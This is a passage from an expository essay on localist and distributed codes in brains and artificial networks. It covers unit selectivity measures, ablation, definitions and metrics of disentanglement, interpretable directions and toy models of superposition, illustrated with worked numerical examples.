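Bowers's answer refutes the objection that a localist needs a unit for every slice of toast ever eaten. It doesn't settle where one class ends and the next begins, because the ability to tell things apart comes in degrees. Someone may distinguish two tulips side by side and confuse them an hour later. Bowers also says that a pattern over many neurons represents the look of a particular tulip, which is what his opponents say about tulips in general. The two sides still disagree about whether some familiar classes have a unit as well. Barwich, in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019),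 finds the case for such units too weak, because it rests on showing that they are possible.

### Networks that learn localist units

Artificial networks avoid some of these difficulties, because an experimenter can record every unit and, for a small task, present every possible input. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, credits Berkeley and colleagues with the first such recordings from PDP networks. For each hidden unit, they made a plot with one dot per input. A dot's horizontal position showed the unit's activity, and its vertical position was arbitrary, to keep the dots from overlapping. If all the dots for one class were separate from the rest, the unit had learned to distinguish that class.

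Berkeley and colleagues found some localist units in networks with Gaussian units, which respond most at one level of total input and less on either side. They found none in networks with the usual units, whose activity always rises with their input. Bowers concludes that whether a PDP network has distributed codes depends on how it is built.

Bowers and his colleagues later obtained localist units in networks with the usual kind of unit by changing the task. They modeled short-term memory with recurrent networks, in which earlier activity feeds back into the hidden layer. Networks trained to recall single items learned distributed codes, while very similar networks trained to recall sequences learned localist codes, with units that responded selectively to individual items.

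One proposed explanation for why networks learn units dedicated to single words is the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network represents four words as the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. Each pattern is clear by itself. But holding the first two words at once turns on all four units, and so does holding the last two, so the activity doesn't show which pair is present. With one unit per word, each pair would activate its own two units. Training a network to keep several words active at once should therefore favor dedicated units.

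The superposition catastrophe affects some distributed codes more than others. For example, a network could have five on-off units in a ring and represent five words, each by activating a different pair of neighbouring units. Every unit is then active for two words, so the code meets both clauses of the 1986 definition, yet each of the ten possible pairs of words activates a different set of units. The code fails with three words at once, because five of the ten possible triples activate all five units and so cannot be told apart. On this account, the advantage of dedicated units should grow with the number of items a network has to hold at once.

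Bowers also cites localist units in deep networks (those with many hidden layers) trained on one item at a time, so superposition can't be the whole explanation. He adds that Plaut and McClelland expect training to discover representations that suit the task, so localist units that emerge from training must have some advantage. That is a fair use of their principle, but it doesn't undermine their approach, because they had predicted localist-like codes for tasks in which similar inputs need unrelated outputs. They place such codes at one end of a continuum, however, and don't consider them strictly localist.

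Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, looked for the conditions more systematically. Their standard networks sorted 500 patterns of 500 bits into ten classes. All members of a class shared a block of 50 ones, and the rest of each pattern was random. A hidden unit counted as localist for class *A* if it separated that class perfectly from everything else:

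$$\min(\text{activity for } A) - \max(\text{activity for all other inputs}) > 0.05$$

They also counted units that switched off only for one class. Usually 0 to 10 per cent of the hidden units passed. If a unit's activity were unrelated to class, the chance of it separating 50 particular patterns from the other 450 in this way would be less than one in 10⁶⁹.

The number of localist units depended heavily on the training setup. It fell sharply when the output layer had one unit per class, perhaps because the network then needed fewer of them in lower layers. It rose with dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of hidden units at each step. Networks without dropout had 18 localist units on average, and networks with 90 per cent dropout had 74. With only ten classes, many of these units must have responded to the same class as another unit, which would help a network that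 keeps losing units.

Corrupting the shared blocks reduced the number of localist units. In the standard networks, these units disappeared when about 40 per cent of each block was missing. The units may therefore have detected the block rather than the class, since the two coincide in the standard data. Gale and colleagues raise the same worry about photographs, where a unit that seems to detect tanks might instead detect the blue sky behind them.

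### How the measure changes the answer

In his 2017 article, Bowers wrote that dozens of studies had found highly selective units in deep networks. Some studies recorded units' responses to real images. Others used activation maximisation, in which an algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make one unit more active. If the final image looks like a lighthouse, the unit appears to detect lighthouses, but the image shows only what activates the unit most. The unit may respond somewhat less strongly to many other things.

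Three years later, Bowers and others reached a much more negative conclusion in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020). They compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. Such measures can give very different results for the same unit. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 photographs show butterflies, and a unit is fully active for 19 of the butterflies and one other photograph, and silent for the rest.

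| Measure | How to calculate it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Butterflies as a share of the photographs that activate the unit | 0.95 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | Mean activity for butterflies minus mean activity for the rest, divided by the sum of the two means | 0.999 |
| Hit rate | Share of butterflies that activate the unit | 0.19 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of other photographs that activate the unit | 0.0001 |
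| Strict localist selectivity | Lowest activity for a butterfly minus highest activity for anything else | −1 |

By the first two measures, this is an almost perfect butterfly unit, but it misses 81 out of 100 butterflies. Gale and colleagues found that precision and CCMAS gave misleadingly high scores for real units too. The most selective units in AlexNet missed many members of their class, responded to many non-members, or both. The team also examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that researchers had described as object detectors. They concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that no unit came close to the "grandmother cell" units in recurrent networks.

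This is strong evidence against units that stand for whole object classes, but weaker evidence against other kinds of interpretable units. The invented unit would detect butterflies poorly, but it might be excellent at detecting butterflies with their wings open. Whether it passes depends on which entity the experimenter has in mind.

### Removing or forcing a unit

A unit can be highly selective for a concept without the network relying on it. Removing the unit is one test of this, but the result can mislead in both directions. Suppose an output unit reports "red" whenever its total input exceeds 0.5, and two identical units each send it an input of 1 when they respond to something red. Removing either one doesn't change the output, although both carry the information. Now suppose the threshold is 1.5, and the output unit receives 1 from a single unit for red and 1 from a unit that is always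 on. Removing the always-on unit stops the network from reporting red, although that unit carries no information about colour.

Experiments on larger networks have given conflicting results. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that the deletion "improves classification performance". By contrast, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews earlier experiments in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. It also describes a case in which cumulatively removing units suggested that selectivity helps. Redundant units may hide the effect of removing just one.

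The review also points out that removing a unit shows only whether a trained network depends on it. Even if it does, different training might have produced a network that performs equally well without a selective unit.

Removing a unit is more informative when it damages one ability and spares a closely related one. When Lakretz and colleagues silenced the plural unit, the network did worse with plural subjects but not with singular ones. Removing a unit that was always on would probably have affected both. The network needed the plural unit for the task, but it also represented number elsewhere.

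Setting a unit to a chosen value tests whether the unit can change what the network does. Arora and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they rescaled a single unit in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the chosen value may lie outside the unit's normal range and produce an effect that would never occur otherwise.

In an experiment by Cerf and colleagues, patients could control their own neurons by concentrating on one of two overlaid pictures. *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010) reports that they often managed it on the first trial. By Roy's account, the target picture became fully visible in 596 of 864 trials, or 69 per cent. The other picture did so in 202 trials, and time ran out in the remaining 66. Excluding the trials that timed out, the patients succeeded about 75 per cent of the time.

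The result shows that thinking of a picture can change the firing of a neuron that responds to it. It doesn't show that the neuron codes only for that picture, because the neuron had to distinguish the target from just one competitor at a time. Page's imagined great-aunt cell could likewise distinguish his grandmother from a wrestler. The result also doesn't show that the patient's brain uses the neuron to recognise the picture, because the experimenters' computer turned the firing into a change on the screen.

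More recent recordings suggest that many hippocampal neurons contribute to representing a category. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) reports recordings of 721 neurons in 24 patients as they remembered pictures from five categories. A decoding model used a large share of the neurons for each category, but used each neuron only at certain moments. This is evidence against each category having one dedicated neuron in the recorded samples. However, a decoder can use neurons that the brain does not use for the same purpose, a caution that Bowers endorses in his criticism of the work on faces.

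### Interpretable as trained, or by design

Training current language models produces some interpretable units and many that respond to a mix of concepts. Arora and colleagues' success with individual units doesn't imply that most units have a clear meaning, and the 2025 survey of concept descriptions suggests that many don't. Some researchers have therefore begun to build models in ways that make interpretable units more likely.

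In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each unit had only a few connections, and then stripped the network down to the parts it needed for a simple task. The remaining units often matched concepts that people can name. Nobody chose those concepts in advance, so the researchers still had to find the matching units, but the sparsity made them easier to find. Sparser weights also made the models less capable, and the method worked only for small models.

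Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, wants to build the localist structure in. He proposes a "locality dial" that makes a language model more localist or more distributed. It acts on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each position in a text draws on the others. Diederich divides the positions into blocks that correspond to rules or topics, and adds a penalty to the usual training error:

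$$\text{loss} = \text{task error} + \sum_{h,i} \alpha_i^{(h)}\left(\lVert W_{Q,i}^{(h)}\rVert + \lVert W_{K,i}^{(h)}\rVert\right) + \beta\lVert W_V\rVert^2$$

*h* is one of the model's attention heads, which run in parallel, and *i* is a block. The two matrices inside the sum hold the weights that head *h* uses to compare positions in block *i*, and *α* is the dial setting. The last term restrains a separate set of weights. Hinton shrank the weights in the family-tree network in a way that worked like a penalty on their squares, which hardly affects weights that are already small. The norms in Diederich's sum are not squared, so the pressure on a group of weights stays constant as the group shrinks and can push the whole group to exactly zero. Diederich derives a threshold for *α* above which each head should keep weights for only one block.

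The guarantee depends on a margin *δ*, by which the right positions must outscore the wrong ones before the model converts scores into attention. If *M* positions lie outside the right block and *τ* is a scaling constant called the temperature, the share of attention that goes to them is at most

$$\frac{M e^{-\delta/\tau}}{1 + M e^{-\delta/\tau}}$$

With 1,000 such positions and a *δ* of ten times *τ*, this limit is about 4 per cent. With a *δ* of five times *τ* it is 87 per cent, which guarantees very little. Diederich assumes the margin, and a model with a large margin already attends mostly to the right block, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The theorems are also about blocks of text positions, and do not show that any single hidden unit will stand for one concept.

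Diederich's system can start without a complete list of blocks because it recruits a new one when the expected drop in uncertainty about where to attend exceeds the penalty for the extra block plus a fixed threshold. Someone has to set that threshold, as with the vigilance parameter in Page's networks. If it is too low, the system divides the material too finely, and if it is too high, different things stay in the same block.

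## Disentangled representations as distributed codes with meaningful units

Weight-sparse training and Diederich's locality dial are ways of adding interpretable units to an ordinary distributed network. Many deep-learning researchers see no conflict between interpretable units and distributed representation. They define a distributed representation by how independently its parts can vary, and their ideal is a code in which each part varies with one property of the input.

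### Elements that can vary separately

A footnote in *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives three conditions for a distributed representation: several elements "can be independently varied", each concept activates several features, and each feature helps to represent many concepts. The first condition is new, and the other two come from the 1986 definition. The chapter of the same name in the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) uses only the new condition, defining distributed representations as those that consist of "many elements that can be set separately from each other". The opposite is a one-hot code, which has one unit per category and only one unit active at a time.

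This moves the emphasis from units that entities share to attributes that vary independently. The textbook's example is a code for animals with entries such as "has fur" and "number of legs". Cats and dogs have the same values for both, so much of what a network learns about cats carries over to dogs. Hinton and colleagues had explained the same effect by the overlap between patterns, which in the textbook's example consists of named attributes.

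The two definitions cover slightly different codes. Goodfellow and colleagues exclude methods that compare an input with a set of stored templates and activate every template to some degree, because those activities can't readily be controlled separately. For a similar reason, coarse coding, the main example from 1986, only partly meets their definition. Two units whose circles don't overlap can never both be active for the same dot.

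Separate control doesn't guarantee meaningful units either. In code B for coloured shapes, all four patterns of the two units occur, so each unit can be on or off regardless of the other's state. Yet changing only the colour, from a red circle to a blue one, switches both units.

Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, give a small distributed code in which every unit has a plain meaning. Its three units count the vowels, consonants and other characters in a word or punctuation mark, so *mouse* is (3, 2, 0) and *cat* is (1, 2, 0). They cite the 1986 chapter for the term "distributed" and treat "human-interpretable" as a further property that such a code may or may not have. Because their code has too few attributes, the opening and closing brackets have the same vector, (0, 0, 1).

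### Counting codes and regions

The usual argument for distributed codes in deep learning is that they can represent more patterns than one-hot codes of the same size. A network that can set *n* on-off features separately has 2ⁿ possible patterns, whereas a one-hot code with *n* units has only *n*. With ten units, the distributed code has 1,024 patterns and the one-hot code has ten.

That is an upper limit, because features that depend on the same input constrain one another. Suppose the input is two numbers, a point on a plane, and each feature is on when a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold. Each feature then draws a straight line across the plane and is on to one side of it. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. Each new line can cross all the earlier ones, so the tenth line crosses nine others, which divide it into ten pieces, and each piece cuts a region in two. Ten lines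 therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. For *n* features and *d* input numbers, the maximum is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

which for ten features in a plane is 1 + 10 + 45. The ten features need only 30 numbers, two weights and a threshold each. A one-hot code would need 56 units, each with its own parameters, to mark the same regions. If there are at least as many input numbers as features, all 2ⁿ patterns are possible.

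Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a network with fewer parameters than regions can give sensible answers in regions where it has seen no examples, but can't give arbitrary answers there. As with Thorpe's semi-local code, a single output unit can't group red cars with green trucks while leaving out green cars and red trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues see this limit as helpful, since people rarely want such classes.

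The number of regions doesn't depend on whether the features mean anything. Ten lines drawn at random also divide a plane into 56 regions. But Goodfellow and colleagues want a network to learn about attributes such as glasses without seeing them on every kind of face, and that requires features that correspond to the attributes.

### Definitions of disentanglement

Bengio and colleagues want a representation to go "beyond being distributed" and disentangle the factors of variation, the separate sources of difference among inputs, such as the lighting in a photograph and the shape of the object. A disentangled code keeps information about the lighting in a separate part, in case a later task needs it, whereas a unit that is invariant to lighting discards that information.

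Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the common intuition that a change in one factor should change one element of the representation.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations instead. In their example, an object on a grid can step sideways, step up or down, or move one step round a circle of colours. An object that leaves the grid at one edge reappears at the opposite one. Each kind of step changes one property and leaves the other two alone. The steps of one kind form a group in the mathematical sense, meaning that any two of them combine into another and each can be undone. The full set of transformations is then a product of three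 groups:

$$G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$$

Let *f*(*w*) be the pattern of activity for a state *w* of this world. The representation is disentangled, relative to this division of *G*, if two things hold. Every transformation *g* of the world must have a matching transformation of the activity, so that

$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$$

And the space of activity patterns must split into three parts, each of which changes only under its own group.

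One of their solutions gives each property two units and arranges its values around a circle. On a grid with four columns, the horizontal positions become (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each step to the right is a quarter turn, and the fourth returns to the start.

Whether a code counts as disentangled depends on how *G* is divided. If one subgroup contains all changes of position, a code can mix horizontal and vertical position and still be disentangled. By this definition, no code can disentangle rotations about the three axes of space, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the reverse order.

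More importantly for single units, Higgins and colleagues don't require the parts to line up with the units, so a code can satisfy their definition without any interpretable units. They also write that their definition keeps the usual requirement that a single dimension encode at most one factor, but this holds only if one first chooses dimensions that line up with the parts.

### Colour and size, rotated by 45 degrees

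Consider objects that differ only in colour, *c*, from blue (−1) through purple (0) to red (1), and in size, *s*, from small (−1) to large (1). One code has a unit for each factor. A second code rotates the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{c + s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Object | Colour unit | Size unit | Unit *u* | Unit *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium red | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
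| Large purple | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Large red | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Large blue | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Small red | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The rotation loses no information. Colour is (*u* − *v*)/√2 and size is (*u* + *v*)/√2, so a later unit can recover either with two connections instead of one. But neither *u* nor *v* represents colour or size alone. Unit *u* has the same activity for a medium red object and a large purple one, so an observer also needs *v* to tell them apart.

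By the definition of Higgins and colleagues, the second code is still disentangled, because a change of colour moves the pattern along one diagonal and a change of size moves it along the other. Most of the scores that researchers use would disagree. One of them, the mutual information gap (MIG), measures how much information each unit carries about each factor. For each factor it takes the most informative unit, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy, which is the information needed to specify it fully:

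$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(\text{best unit}; z_k) - I(\text{second-best unit}; z_k)}{H(z_k)}$$

Here *K* is the number of factors and *z*ₖ is one of them. Suppose three colours and three sizes occur in all nine combinations equally often, so each factor has an entropy of 1.58 bits. In the first code, each unit carries all 1.58 bits about its own factor and none about the other, so the score is 1. In the rotated code, each unit carries 0.61 bits about each factor, so the score is 0.

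The circular code for the grid also scores 0, because each of its two units for horizontal position carries 1.5 of the 2 bits, leaving no gap between them. So a code that Higgins and colleagues offer as a model of disentanglement can get the worst possible score. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, warns that the metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

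### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the axes

Suppose colour and size vary independently, each with the same normal distribution. Then *u* and *v* are also independent and have that same distribution. One graphics program could draw objects from *c* and *s*, and another could start from *u* and *v*, undo the rotation and draw the same objects. Both programs would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so the images alone give a network no evidence about which pair of numbers generated them.

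Locatello and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond normal distributions to any set of independent, continuously varying factors. They convert each factor to its percentile, and the percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution. They then rotate the axes and reverse both conversions. If colour and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, an object at (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1) on the normal scale, (1.41, 0) after a turn of 45 degrees, and (0.92, 0.50) at the end. The new factors are independent and evenly spread, like the old ones, but each depends on both colour and size. Since infinitely many rotations work, infinitely many sets of factors fit the same images.

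The standard training method is the β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns each image into a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² for every unit in a small layer. The method draws each unit's activity at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and a decoder network tries to redraw the image from the result. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

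where *x* is the image and *z* the pattern of activity. The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second is a penalty on using the units, which for a single unit equals ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²). A unit that ignores the image, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, costs nothing. Raising *β* above 1 makes information more expensive.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with the β-VAE and five related methods on seven sets of images, using 50 random starting points for each setting. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and chance explained the rest. When they took the settings that scored best on one set of images by one metric and used them on other images with another metric, the result matched or beat a random choice only 54.9 per cent of the time. Someone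 without labels therefore had no reliable way to identify the runs with good disentanglement.

### What restores the axes

The theorem covers arbitrary models, so a method can avoid its conclusion by assuming something about the data or the network. The β-VAE already contains such an assumption, because its encoder gives each unit a separate variance, which can favour one set of axes over another. Many researchers had instead credited the target distribution *p*(*z*), which treats the units as independent, but a standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation and so can't favour any set of axes.

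Suppose the decoder can tolerate noise with a variance of 0.01 in colour and 0.25 in size. With one unit per factor, the variances contribute 2.1 to the penalty. In the rotated code, the noise variance in colour is the average of the variances in *u* and *v*, so both units must have a variance of about 0.01, and the contribution rises to 3.6. The means contribute the same amount in both codes, so training the β-VAE should favour the original axes. If the decoder tolerated equal noise in colour and size, the penalty would be the same for both codes and training would favour neither.

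Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested this explanation by replacing the separate variances with a more flexible distribution. The β-VAE's average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on one standard set of images and from 0.23 to 0.06 on another, and four other scores also fell. The separate variances clearly help, but even with them the β-VAE scored far below 1.

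Simon and colleagues also prove that the factors can be identified without labels, even when they are correlated, if two main conditions and some technical ones hold. Each factor must change the image in a direction at right angles to the changes that the others produce, and every combination of factor values must be possible. The rotated code can meet the first condition if colour and size have equally large effects on the image, but it fails the second. If colour and size each range from −1 to 1, *u* can reach 1.41 only when *v* is 0, so some combinations of *u* and *v* are impossible.

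They present this as a challenge to the view that disentanglement without labels is impossible. But it doesn't contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, who had said that a learner needs assumptions of this sort. In 720 training runs on artificial data, models that enforced the right angles recovered the factors much better than models that didn't, often almost perfectly. The data was built to satisfy both conditions, so these runs don't show how often natural images satisfy them.

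Labels are the most direct remedy, since a few objects of known colour are enough to find the colour axis in the example. Weaker information can also work. Suppose the objects come in two known batches, and sizes vary twice as much in the second. Colour and size are independent in both batches, but *u* and *v* have a correlation of 0.6 in the second, which rules them out as the independent factors. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) says that side information of this kind resolves the problem for nonlinear models. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists restrictions on the decoder and sparsity as alternatives, and *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) discusses using several views of the same thing. Higgins and colleagues propose letting the learner act on the world to find out what stays the same, and *Symmetry-Based Disentangled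 Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) claims in its title that such interaction is necessary.

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, studies the case where the batch each object belongs to is unknown. Wu assumes that the factors form several clusters, each with a normal distribution, and that the decoder is piecewise linear, as many common networks are. Under further conditions on both, the full distribution of the data determines the factors up to a global linear transformation, such as a rotation by 45 degrees, and a shift. To rule out such a rotation, Wu has to assume that the factors are independent within each cluster.

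Brains may have their own constraint, because firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy. Suppose colour and size are spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. A colour unit needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, whereas *u* needs 1.41. If energy is the average squared activity, the two separate units use 2.67 in total and the two mixed ones use 4.67. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves for a simple linear case that in the codes that use the least energy, each neuron responds to at most one factor.

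Which code is more efficient depends on which combinations of colour and size occur. If no object were extreme in both, so that |*c*| + |*s*| never exceeded 1, the mixed units would need a baseline of only 0.71 and would be more efficient. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) develops this into a general theory, and uses it to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, mixed information about place and reward in some experiments and kept it separate in others. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives conditions under which the most efficient codes are identical except for the order of their neurons, so that the efficiency of the whole code determines what each neuron responds to.

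### How the definitions classify a disentangled code

A code can represent the nine combinations of three colours and three sizes with one unit for colour and one for size. Under the definitions, its status is much like that of Thorpe's semi-local code. It is distributed relative to whole objects by the 1986 clauses, but it violates the no-meaning condition, and it is localist relative to the two factors.

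Relative to particular colours, the code is neither localist nor distributed, because one unit represents red, purple and blue by different levels of activity. Hinton and colleagues rejected a code that used a single graded unit for apes in the same way.

Roy would call the colour and size units localist. He would find it harder to say the same of *u* and *v*, although they carry the same information about the objects and satisfy the same two clauses. His criterion, like the no-meaning condition, therefore depends on the choice of axes. That choice affects how many connections a later unit needs, how much noise the code tolerates and how much energy it uses, so it is more than a matter of description.

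It is less certain that meaningful units help a network learn. Locatello and colleagues found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks, though few of their models were well disentangled. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that Montero and colleagues found no necessary link between disentanglement and success on new combinations of familiar attributes. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), the same group later showed that highly disentangled models can still fail on new combinations when the factors interact. A network with one unit for colour and another for size may still fail on a colour and size it has never seen together.

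## Interpretable directions in place of interpretable units

In the rotated code for colour and size, neither unit stands for either property, but a different weighted sum of the two units' activities recovers each one. The weights in each sum define a direction in the space whose coordinates are the units' activities. A researcher who interprets these directions doesn't need the units to be meaningful. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

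The idea of interpreting directions instead of units came from within the PDP school. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) credit Smolensky with proposing in 1986 that looking at a network along axes other than its units can reveal interpretable structure, and they built a search method on that proposal in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) called the activities of single units "subsymbols", fine-grained constituents that combine in large numbers to make up one concept that people would use to describe a task.

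Smolensky (1990) used a code with interpretable units as an example of distributed representation in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The example was the output layer of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. That layer has one unit for each phonetic feature. The vowel in *we* switches on the units for "front" and "tensed", among others, and leaves those for "back" and "nasal" off. Each sound is a pattern over many units and each unit serves many sounds, so the layer is distributed by the 1986 definition, even though every unit has a label.

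He also gave a rule for combining patterns, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) restates. If Ψ(*p*) is the pattern for a statement *p*, the pattern for several statements together is the sum of their patterns:

$$\Psi(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots) = \Psi(p_1) + \Psi(p_2) + \dots$$

If "red" has the pattern (2, 1, 0) and "square" has (0, 1, 2), a red square has their sum, (2, 2, 2). Smolensky called this superposition too, but here the term means only that patterns add, which holds even if every feature has its own unit. Most work on directions assumes something like it. The usual example comes from the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models use for words. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the one for *woman* gives roughly the vector for *queen*, as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

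### When the units have a special status

In some layers it makes no sense to ask what a unit means. Suppose we apply a random invertible transformation to all of a model's word vectors and build the reverse transformation into the next weights. The new model gives the same output for every input, but each coordinate of its word vectors is now a different mixture of the old coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain what it means for a layer to have no privileged basis, which is that there is no reason to prefer the old coordinates to the new ones.

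An activation function gives the units a special status because it acts on each of them separately. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. When ReLU acts on the rotated units *u* and *v*, it changes the medium red object's pattern from (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0). An object halfway between purple and red and halfway between medium and large already has the pattern (0.71, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the network can no longer distinguish the two objects. If ReLU acted on the original colour and size units, it would merge blue with purple instead. The information a layer preserves therefore depends on how its features align with its units, and training may bring them into alignment.

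*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether units are more interpretable than other directions in a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, trained to recognise places. If they were not, randomly rotating the layer would change which concepts appeared but not the overall level of interpretability. Interpretability fell, and larger rotations reduced it further. The units were therefore more interpretable than random directions, though a well-chosen direction might still be more interpretable than a unit.

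### Composition and superposition

Rotating a localist code so that every feature involves every unit makes it distributed under the 1986 definition. Olah sets this case aside as trivial in his 2023 note because rotation doesn't change the angles or distances between patterns. He is interested in two other ways a code can be distributed, which he calls composition and superposition.

A code uses composition when it represents an object by combining independent features, such as a colour and a shape. It uses superposition when features share units because there are more features than units. Thorpe's semi-local code for coloured shapes uses composition, and his highly distributed code for them uses superposition.

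The strategies compete because both use up patterns. A layer of *m* on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns, and *n* features that can occur in any combination need 2ⁿ of them, so the layer can hold at most *m* such features. If only one feature can ever be present, every pattern can stand for a different one. Between these extremes, if at most *k* of the *n* features are active at once, the code needs

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} \le 2^m$$

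For ten units, which have 1,024 patterns, this gives the following limits.

| Most features active at once | Largest possible number of features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 18 |
| Any number | 10 |

These limits apply only to the number of patterns. A single later unit may be unable to read a code that reaches the limits, as with Thorpe's highly distributed code.

Olah points out that a network has to trade off two advantages that people often credit to distributed codes at once, because the advantages come from different sources. Composition lets a network apply what it learns about one object to others that share its features, and superposition lets it represent more things than it has units. The 1,024 patterns of ten units can represent either all the combinations of ten features or 1,024 unrelated items, but not both. People who argue for distributed codes by counting patterns,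 as is common in deep learning, therefore need to specify which advantage they mean.

### Five features in a plane

With graded activities, a layer of two units can store five features. The two activities are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and each feature's pattern is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with the five arrows spaced 72 degrees apart. The patterns of active features add together. The reading of one active feature along another's direction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two steps apart.

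| Direction read | Feature 1 active | Features 1 and 2 active | Features 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When one feature is active, the reading is 1 along its own direction and at most 0.31 along any other, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies it correctly. The threshold also works when features 1 and 2 are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active, the readings are only 0.19 along their own directions and 0.62 along the direction of feature 2, which is absent. The threshold therefore misses both active features and falsely detects feature 2. The same kind of error occurs for five of the ten possible pairs.

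If features are always fully on or off, the layer still contains the information, because the combined arrow for features 1 and 3 has a length of 0.62, while feature 2 alone would have a length of 1. A later network with enough layers could use this difference. If features can be partly active, features 1 and 3 together produce the same arrow as feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. The superposition catastrophe is a similar ambiguity, but it arises when a network has to hold several whole patterns at once.

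The errors matter more when features are often on together. Suppose each of the five features is on with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The layer can dedicate its two units to two of the features and estimate the other three by their average value. Or it can store all five in the pentagon, with the readings scaled and thresholded so that a feature that is on alone reads as exactly 1 and the others as 0. At *p* = 0.05, the total squared error averages 0.14 for dedicated units and 0.03 for the pentagon. At *p* = 0.5, it averages 0.75 and 1.51. The errors are equal when each feature is on about a quarter of the time.

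If one unit's axis lies along feature 1, that unit's activity is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. An experimenter who recorded only from this unit would find that it responds to three features, which may have nothing in common. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic.

### What the toy models learned

Nobody trained the pentagon in this example. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would produce something like it. They made artificial data from *n* features, each of which was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network had to squeeze all the features into *m* hidden units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reconstruct them:

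$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here *x* lists the features, and each column of *W* is the direction that the network uses for one of them. The network uses the same weights to encode the features and to read them back. A negative *b* acts as the threshold and removes small readings that come from other features.

In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance with five hidden units. Without a ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and discarded the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when all features were always active. As features became rarer, it stored more than five, beginning with less important ones. At first it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Two opposite features can share one dimension if they rarely occur together, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

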